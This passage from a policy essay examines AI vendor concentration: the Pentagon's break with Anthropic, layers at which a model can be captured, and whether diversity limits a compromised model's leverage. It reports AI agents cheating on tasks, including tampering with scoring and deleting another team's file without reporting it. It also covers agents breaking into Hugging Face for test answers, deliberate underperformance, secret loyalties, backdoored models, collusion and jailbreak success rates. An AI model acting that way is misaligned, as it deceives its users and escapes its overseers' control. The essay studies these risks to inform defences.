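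Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designation followed on March 3. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Many civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it was disabling its version and told employees on March 2 to identify alternatives.

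### Seven months to replace one model

Before the break with Anthropic, a Pentagon official predicted that disentangling the systems would be extremely painful, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in the war with Iran, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

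Replacing Claude could take a long time, according to Scientific American, because staff had to remove it from each system separately and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on classified networks. People who had used Claude for months had also learned its particular weaknesses and would have to learn another model's.

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic also created work for Palantir. Jeans and Stone reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's software. Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* described how the military kept using Claude through Maven in attacks on Iran after the ban.

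Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10 and that Maven had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The original target was the end of August. OpenAI, Google and xAI took over much of the work.

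Michael said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had a strong reason to present the move as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. But that official blamed features the government systems lacked, such as AI agents and access to email, and did not compare the models themselves.

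A private company without classified systems could probably switch in much less than seven months. But the Pentagon had more notice than most customers would get, since it chose when to leave and could keep using Claude while it prepared replacements. Customers of Fable 5 had a few hours' notice in June.

### Who had leverage over whom?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The Pentagon's main evidence was a December 2025 meeting. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon there that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If that was the arrangement, Anthropic could have delayed an operation by not answering. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control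 over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it made no military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said its two bans reflected what it knew about the model's limits. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which suggests it did not mean to exploit the Pentagon's dependence.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law about sabotage by an adversary.

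The order also describes how little control Anthropic had over the Claude models already installed on Pentagon systems. The company could not read the military's prompts, change the models, or switch them off. Its usage policy was only a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. In court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

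A parallel case in Washington had the opposite outcome. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court there refused to suspend that designation, and on September 25 it upheld it two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the military considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

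The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate installed models from future ones. Anthropic could not interfere with a model already running, but it would train the next one, and tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. The Pentagon was right to worry about depending on a single company for future models. But any vendor could alter its next model, so this risk is a better reason to use several vendors than to exclude Anthropic.

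The Pentagon had more leverage over Anthropic than its own spending would suggest. Its contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Hegseth put much more at stake by also threatening Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is an example of the bundling Clayton and colleagues describe.

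Anthropic still did not give in to the threat, so it valued the two bans more than the expected loss. The Pentagon then gave up a product it had valued, but other parts of the government did not. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

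Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month. The Pentagon now has several vendors, which gives it a better fallback if one refuses a demand. Each vendor is also easier to replace and so has less bargaining power. Whether that is good depends partly on what the Pentagon demands, because the limits Anthropic defended were meant to protect other people as well.

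Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

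Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not automatically bring the work back. As MeriTalk notes, the California ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose other vendors by lawful means.

### A shared host state

Several AI tools can all depend on one foreign state. Ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British prime minister, run on American models, according to a freedom-of-information answer. British officials are foreign nationals under American law, so orders like the one in June could cover them, whichever American vendors supplied the models.

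A count of tools does not show how much each one matters. One of the ten might only summarize meetings, and the eleventh would give Britain little protection if it could not do the work of the others. Officials could learn more by listing the tasks they could not go a month without and testing a model from outside the United States on each.

If the American government used this power, its own companies would lose sales, and allies would have more reason to fund alternatives, as Europe did with satellite navigation. These consequences make a broad cut-off of Britain unlikely. A narrow one is easier to imagine, because foreign users lost access under the June order even though it was not aimed at Britain or any other particular country.

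### Shared clouds and chips

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5, so a customer can keep using it if one of their clouds breaks down. This did not help in June, when the order removed the model from every cloud at once. A company that buys both Anthropic and OpenAI models through one Microsoft account can switch between them, but it loses both if Microsoft closes the account.

A cloud company can withhold service by suspending a customer or giving scarce capacity to someone else. It may also be able to read or change data on machines it controls, although encryption and contracts can limit this.

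Companies can also affect access at a layer they don't control. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud, and a report by Amazon researchers led to the order that took Fable 5 off the market.

A cutoff by a chipmaker would take effect more slowly. If Nvidia stopped selling to a cloud company, the chips already in the company's data centers would keep working, and customers might not notice for months. The shortage would grow as demand rose and old chips failed. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so vendors can reduce their dependence on Nvidia. But Google and Amazon, like Nvidia, rely on TSMC to manufacture their chips, and a long stoppage there would affect nearly everyone.

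Someone could in principle watch or change a model's work through its chips, but this would require a hidden weakness in the hardware or in the software that runs it. Capturing a model this way would be much harder than changing a filter or ordering a vendor to stop.

### The gateway as a single point of failure

Companies often install a gateway to make several vendors easy to use, but an intruder who compromises the gateway can gain a lot, as the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 showed. The altered versions of LiteLLM ran on the machines of whoever installed them, so the intruder did not need to break into any model vendor.

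A gateway needs a key, which works like a password, for each vendor it connects to. If a company used LiteLLM with five vendors and stored the keys on an infected machine, the intruder could steal all five keys. The altered versions were available only briefly, but a stolen key keeps working until its owner cancels it. Passwords for databases or cloud services on the same machine were also at risk.

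A sixth vendor would have made this worse by adding a sixth key. Companies that kept using an older version they had already checked were better protected, because the altered code reached only machines that installed the new versions. Companies can also give each key a spending limit, keep unrelated passwords off the machine, and maintain a direct connection to at least one vendor in case the gateway fails.

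Here is what a captor at each layer could do, and when a second model vendor would help:

| Captor | Withhold | Observe | Alter | Does a second model vendor help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Close an account or retire a model | Read requests sent to its service | Retrain the model or change its filters | Yes, for work the other model can do |
| Host state | Order vendors to stop service | Demand their records | Require changes before a release | Only if another state has authority over it |
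| Cloud company | Suspend an account or ration capacity | Read data on its machines, unless protected | Change the software that runs the model | Only if its model runs on another cloud |
| Chipmaker | Stop selling new chips | Exploit a hidden weakness | Exploit a hidden weakness | Only if it uses other chips |
| Gateway's owner or an intruder | Block requests | Read requests, answers and keys | Switch models or edit answers | No, unless users can bypass the gateway |

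### Open-weight models on one's own machines

An open-weight model offers protection at several of these layers. A hospital that downloads one and runs it on its own computers does not send patients' records to a model vendor or cloud provider. If the developer goes out of business or its government bans exports, the hospital still has a working copy. Nobody can change that copy remotely unless they break into the hospital's systems.

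The Pentagon's experience with Claude shows the value and limits of such a copy. Claude is not open-weight, but Anthropic could not reach the installed versions, so it could not shut them down during an operation. The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic for better models. An open-weight model likewise protects its users from losing the model they have, but they still need someone to publish new ones.

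The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the leading American models. That is a modest handicap for a backup. If the gap is six months, a company that loses its main model can still do roughly what it could six months earlier. It would usually accept that for a few weeks, provided it had already tested the replacement and adapted its software.

For some tasks the gap may not matter. Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi models, and in Anthropic's tests Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration of an attack. But the tests covered one narrow set of tasks, which Anthropic chose to show that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous. Being six months behind is a greater risk for an organization defending its network against attackers who have the newest models than for a hospital using AI to draft letters.

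A company that plans to fall back on a local model must also be able to run it on the day of the cut-off. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips and people who know how to operate them. The company could rent the machines, but then it would depend on a cloud provider again. A smaller model that runs on ordinary office hardware is cheaper and harder to cut off, but it can do less.

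A downloaded model may have been captured before it was published. Someone could have trained it to misbehave only in rare circumstances, and users who keep the file for years would keep the flaw too. Testing the model and comparing it with others may not reveal a well-hidden change. A Chinese open-weight model and an American commercial service at least have different developers in different countries, so neither government could easily tamper with both.

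For most organizations, an open-weight model makes more sense as a backup for essential work than as a complete replacement for commercial models. A government department could use the best commercial model every day and keep a local one for the tasks it could not suspend for a month. During a cut-off, it would lose some quality but could continue those tasks without permission from a vendor or a foreign government.

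## Would diversity limit the leverage of a single AI model?

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is protected from vendors and governments, but not from the model itself. Training may have given the model a tendency nobody intended, or someone may have secretly shaped it to serve their own interests. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls the second possibility "secret loyalties".

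Until users notice such a problem, the harm depends on how much of their work the model does and what it can access. Afterward, it depends on whether they can manage without the model. Having alternatives then reduces the model's leverage, just as it would reduce any other supplier's.

### What a bad model could do

A model that openly refuses a task causes the least trouble, because users can send the task elsewhere. But a model might also deliberately do worse work than it can while appearing to try. Users would have trouble noticing this, since they don't know how good the work could have been.

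Comparing models that do similar work can also help a company notice when one is deliberately underperforming. If one model finds half as many security flaws as the others in similar programs, the company has reason to investigate, even if each of the model's reports looks thorough. The comparison is much less useful when one model is far better than the rest, because its deliberately poor work may still be the best available.

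Using different models limits what a captured model can observe only if the company divides its confidential files among them. If every model reads every file, each additional model is another that could be captured.

A model also needs some way to use what it has seen, such as a web connection, an email account or a memory that carries over between conversations. Taking these away from models that don't need them may protect confidential files better than adding another vendor.

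Altered answers have already reached the public. prue describes two cases from 2025. xAI's Grok began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, which the company attributed to changes in its training reward signals, including the use of user ratings. In both cases, anyone who also used another vendor's model could compare the answers.

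Those changes were easy to spot because they affected many conversations. A captor who wanted to stay hidden would alter very few answers. Suppose a model slants its advice only when a company asks about a particular supplier, which happens 20 times a year. If a second model checks a random 5 percent of all answers, it will check an average of one slanted answer a year, with a 36 percent chance of checking none. The company would do better to check every answer that could lead to a large payment.

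### Counting share task by task

A model's share of the whole market can be a poor guide to its leverage. Suppose a model does 30 percent of a country's AI work. Most of the country's AI work is routine, such as drafting letters, and several other models do it almost as well. The rest is finding serious flaws in the software that runs banks and power stations, which no other model does well.

| | Routine work | Finding serious flaws |
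|---|---|---|
| Part of all AI work | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| This model's share of it | 20% | 100% |
| Value of the work with this model | 100 | 100 |
| Value with the next best model | 98 | 10 |
| Loss if this model stops | 2 | 90 |

The model's 30 percent share would satisfy the 50 percent cap that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. But the banks and power stations have almost no alternative to it for security work, so it has as much leverage over that work as a monopolist would, and diversity in the routine work doesn't reduce that leverage.

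The Pentagon was in a similar position when only Claude could run in its classified cloud. Other models lacked security approval, but one model's large lead in ability would have the same effect.

A modest lead in reliability can give one model a near monopoly on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99.9 percent of the time and another 99 percent of the time, and that any mistake ruins the result. On a task with 10 steps, the first succeeds 99 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, so either would do for most purposes. On a task with 500 steps, the first succeeds 61 percent of the time and the second less than 1 percent.

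AI agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the real gap should usually be smaller. Still, a company that tests its backup only on short tasks could badly overestimate how well the backup would replace the main model.

A model's large lead over its rivals also makes it harder to act on a warning. A company that finds signs of tampering in the model it uses to draft letters can stop using it the same day. A power company might keep using a suspicious model for weeks if no other model could find flaws in its control software, especially if it feared attackers would find the flaws first.

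A regulator who wanted to limit any one model's leverage would therefore need to cap its share of each critical task, and should count only models that have passed a test on that task. For some tasks, only one model would pass. The cap could then be met only by giving up the work or accepting much worse results, so the regulator would have to rely on other protections, such as human review and strict limits on what the model can access.

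Competition can keep such leads from lasting. Forethought argues that a company with rivals has to sell its most advanced systems to keep up, whereas a project with no rivals could keep them for itself. Having several developers gives buyers a choice and, if Forethought is right, also makes it harder for one group to hold a capability nobody else has.

### Five vendors and one compromise

Suppose either one vendor serves a whole market or five vendors each serve a fifth of it. Each vendor has a 1 percent chance each year of being compromised, whether by an intruder, a disloyal employee or a flaw in training, and the five vendors' chances are independent.

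On average, 1 percent of the market is compromised in both cases. With five vendors, the chance that all of them stay safe is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent, so the chance of at least one compromise rises from 1 percent to 4.9 percent. But most of the market is now very unlikely to be compromised. There are ten ways to choose three vendors from five, and any three have about a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of all being compromised, so the chance of three or more compromises is about 1 in 100,000.

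Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a common-cause failure that compromises all five vendors at once. That is about 100 times the chance of three separate compromises, so it accounts for nearly all the risk of losing most of the market. A single vendor facing the same added risk would have a 1.1 percent chance of compromise. Having five vendors still makes a majority compromise about 11 times less likely, compared with about 1,000 times less likely without the common cause.

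Whether five vendors are better than one depends on how the harm grows with the captor's share. In this table, 100 is the harm from a complete capture, and each figure is the average harm to expect in a year:

| Harm requires | One vendor | Five independent vendors | Five vendors with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the market | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| No minimum (proportional to share) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
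| One compromised vendor | 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Diversity helps against attacks that require control over a large share of the AI in use. These probably include attempts to paralyze an economy, take over the running of a government, or win a vote among several models.

In the second row, diversity does not change the average harm. If a compromised model gives its users bad medical advice, the number of people it harms is roughly proportional to its share. With five vendors instead of one, a 1 percent chance of harming everyone becomes a 4.9 percent chance of harming about a fifth of them. A health service might much prefer that, because it could cope with a fifth of its patients needing help but not with all of them. That preference depends on the harm becoming much worse past some point, as in the first row.

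Diversity increases the risk when compromising any one model is enough to cause the harm. If agents from five vendors can all read the same secret formula, a thief needs to compromise only one of them. Likewise, if each agent can delete a database that every department uses, one compromised agent is enough to destroy it. A company can reduce this risk by using fewer models or by not giving all of them access to the same things.

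Adding vendors soon stops lowering the total risk, because a common cause could compromise many of them at once. With nine vendors, the chance that five or more would be compromised separately is about 1 in 80 million, but the total chance of losing most of the market would still be about 0.1 percent, almost all of it from the common cause. Halving the chance of the common cause would therefore halve the total.

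The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and the real one could easily be higher for AI models. Models from different vendors share many of their ordinary mistakes. That doesn't show how often a captor could compromise several vendors, but it makes full independence hard to believe. Independence is especially doubtful when the captor is the model itself, because training the models in similar ways could produce the same unwanted tendency in all of them.

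prue cites war-game simulations in which all five language models tested showed some tendency to escalate conflicts. Those models are old now, but the result illustrates how a government could consult several models and get the same dangerous advice from each. prue also imagines several governments whose AI systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and admits that the scenario is "somewhat absurd and imperfect".

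False information can also cause different models to fail together, even if no one compromises a vendor. In simulated markets run by Ross and colleagues, false commentary that understated an asset's value cut the share of orders that moved the price toward its true value from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so they were partly following instructions, but an attacker could include such instructions too. Models from both Google and Anthropic were vulnerable.

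The five-vendor example also assumes that a small vendor is as secure as a large one. Forethought points out that one large project could spend more on security than any of several smaller ones and would have fewer separate security systems to protect. But it would also be a more valuable target and might attract stronger attacks sooner. Some weak points, such as employees and buildings, increase in number as a project grows, so one very large project could have more of them than several small ones combined.

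Suppose better security reduced the single vendor's own risk of compromise from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. That vendor would then be clearly safer than five ordinary vendors if harm is proportional to the market share compromised, and much safer if one compromise is enough to cause the harm. But with the same common cause, there would still be a 0.3 percent chance that the whole market is compromised, compared with about a 0.1 percent chance that most of it is compromised with five vendors.

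### Several AI projects as checks on one another

Researchers have debated a similar question about the companies that build AI. In a note, Forethought considers whether the West should combine its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Forethought finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that combining them would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

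Rival developers have the expertise to recognize misconduct at another company and an incentive to expose it. They also compete to assure customers that their systems serve the customers' interests rather than the developer's. Merging the developers into one project would remove these pressures. The merged project would also work more closely with the US government, because a president has limited time to deal with separate companies. This would leave fewer independent centers of power.

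Forethought considers whether good design could make a single project safe. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project or the government could reverse these policies, whereas a company that competes for customers has to keep serving them to survive.

Forethought has also studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. prue summarizes three ways this might happen: AI systems could be openly loyal to particular leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to unusually powerful tools for strategy, hacking or war.

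Having several AI developers would help most against exclusive access, because a group planning a coup would face opponents with comparable tools. It would also help against secret loyalties, since the plotters would have to corrupt several companies or hope that the others didn't notice. It would help much less against open loyalty to a leader, because a government can make the same demand of every company under its authority. In 2026, for example, the US government sought limits on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models.

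The main objection is that competition could weaken safety. Developers who fear falling behind may spend less on safety, or refuse to pause when their systems become dangerous. Each additional project also adds a chance that someone will build an AI system with harmful aims. If one such system could cause a catastrophe, more projects would increase the danger, just as using more vendors increases risk when an attacker needs to compromise only one. More projects may also give criminals and foreign governments more places to steal a dangerous model from.

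Forethought accepts that a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, but doubts that the reduction would be large. Teams inside one project could still race, and regulation could slow down several companies without merging them. A combined Western project might also lead China to speed up its own. Competition can also improve safety if developers publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or if customers want safer systems and can identify them.

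After using a model for a day, a customer can tell whether it writes better code, but can't easily tell whether it has a secret loyalty. Competition should therefore reduce visible failures more than hidden ones, unless outsiders test the models and publish the results.

Forethought calls its note rough and says it has limited confidence in the conclusions. It worries most about a small group gaining permanent control of a country. Its preference for several projects seems right for that danger, because gaining such control would usually require an overwhelming advantage. The case for fewer projects is stronger for people who think a single unsafe system is the greater danger, provided the remaining projects would be more careful.

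Both sides assume that AI systems from different developers would not act together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks lists collusion among the main ways groups of AI agents could fail. In some laboratory experiments, AI models have cooperated with each other in ways their instructions did not call for.

If models from five vendors cooperated against their users, they would count as one supplier in the leverage formula, just as allied countries do. But models can behave similarly without cooperating. Two trading agents, for example, may make the same mistake while competing with each other. Developers who want models to check one another should test whether a model reports another model's misconduct, since they can't infer this from its vendor or its score on ordinary tasks.

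### The cost of adding a worse model

Diversity can also mean giving work to a less trustworthy model. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant.

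Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company that divided its work equally among the three would have an average rate of

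(0.8 + 4.1 + 8.0) / 3 = 4.3 percent

Splitting 1,000 similar tasks evenly among the three models would lead to an expected 43 cases of cheating, compared with 8 if GPT-6.2 Astra did them all. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra 80 percent of the tasks and the other two models 10 percent each would lead to about 19.

Suppose each of the three models also has a 1 percent chance of being captured. If the harm from capturing a model is proportional to its share of the work, splitting the work doesn't reduce the average harm from capture, and it raises the rate of ordinary cheating by 3.5 percentage points. The company would then be better off using the best model alone. Splitting could still be worthwhile if losing all its work at once would ruin the company.

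A second OpenAI model would add very little cheating. Gray Swan found a rate of 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, so an equal split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would average just under 1 percent. But a captor inside OpenAI might gain access to both models. The company would have to decide whether independence from OpenAI is worth a higher rate of everyday cheating.

Models from the same vendor can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and InternetUA reports a rate of 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rule that required agencies to use three vendors but set no standard for the models could make the agencies' work much less reliable.

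The company could instead give all the work to GPT-6.2 Astra and have another vendor's model review it. If the reviewer caught half of the cheating, the remaining rate would be 0.4 percent, about a tenth of the rate from an equal split. The reviewer would need to be good at recognizing cheating, but it would not need to be the best at the work. It should also be unable to change the work, so that only one model has the chance to alter it.

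An attacker who can choose between models will choose the weakest, so adding a poorly protected one is more dangerous than the average across models suggests. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get past safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. If a service lets users pick either model, an attacker will face the 5.7 percent rate.

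These tests are not direct evidence of capture, because a model may cheat often without having a secret loyalty, or have one and behave perfectly until a rare situation arises. But cheating and secret loyalty may be related. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also cheating, by looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They did none of Hugging Face's work but still caused it real trouble, so limiting their market share would not have prevented the break-in.

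### Separate agents or a shared one

A group can give each person a separate AI agent instead of using several vendors. This would seem to reduce the power of any one agent, since none would handle everybody's requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent serving everyone. Each of its 77 scenarios involved sharing a budget for AI use, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

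The separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could send each other messages. These are the average results for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good:

| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent |
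|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed in different ways. When the number of users sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request but often acted before reading it.

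Each team in these experiments used a single model, so the results show the effect of separating agents, not of mixing vendors. They also suggest that agents sharing a model don't automatically work well together. But this is only weak evidence that captured models would have trouble cooperating, because these agents served users with competing wishes, and simple changes greatly improved their coordination.

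The shared agent has an advantage because it sees every request and decides whose needs come first, but this would also make it dangerous if someone captured it. At the clinic, a captured agent could read every caller's medical details, refuse appointments to some patients, and reschedule others without good reason. An agent that served one patient would see less, although it could still do harm if the clinic let it change everyone's bookings.

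Paliskara and colleagues found ways to recover much of the lost performance without merging the agents. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent improved results for teams of every size, even when the lead could only give advice. An adviser can still influence the whole group, but users' own agents can ignore it, so capturing it is less useful than capturing an agent that controls everything.

The clinic agents did not need a lead. The researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, use relevant information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the rates for the shared agent without those instructions. For the group orders, a software check that made an agent read its messages before paying turned 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs into successes,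 compared with 46 percent when the researchers only reran them.

Ethereum's clients also work together by following common rules, without a central program directing them. Rules can be captured too, since someone who secretly changes the clinic's instructions could affect every agent. But people can read a short set of instructions and check it for changes much more easily than they can find a hidden loyalty inside a model.
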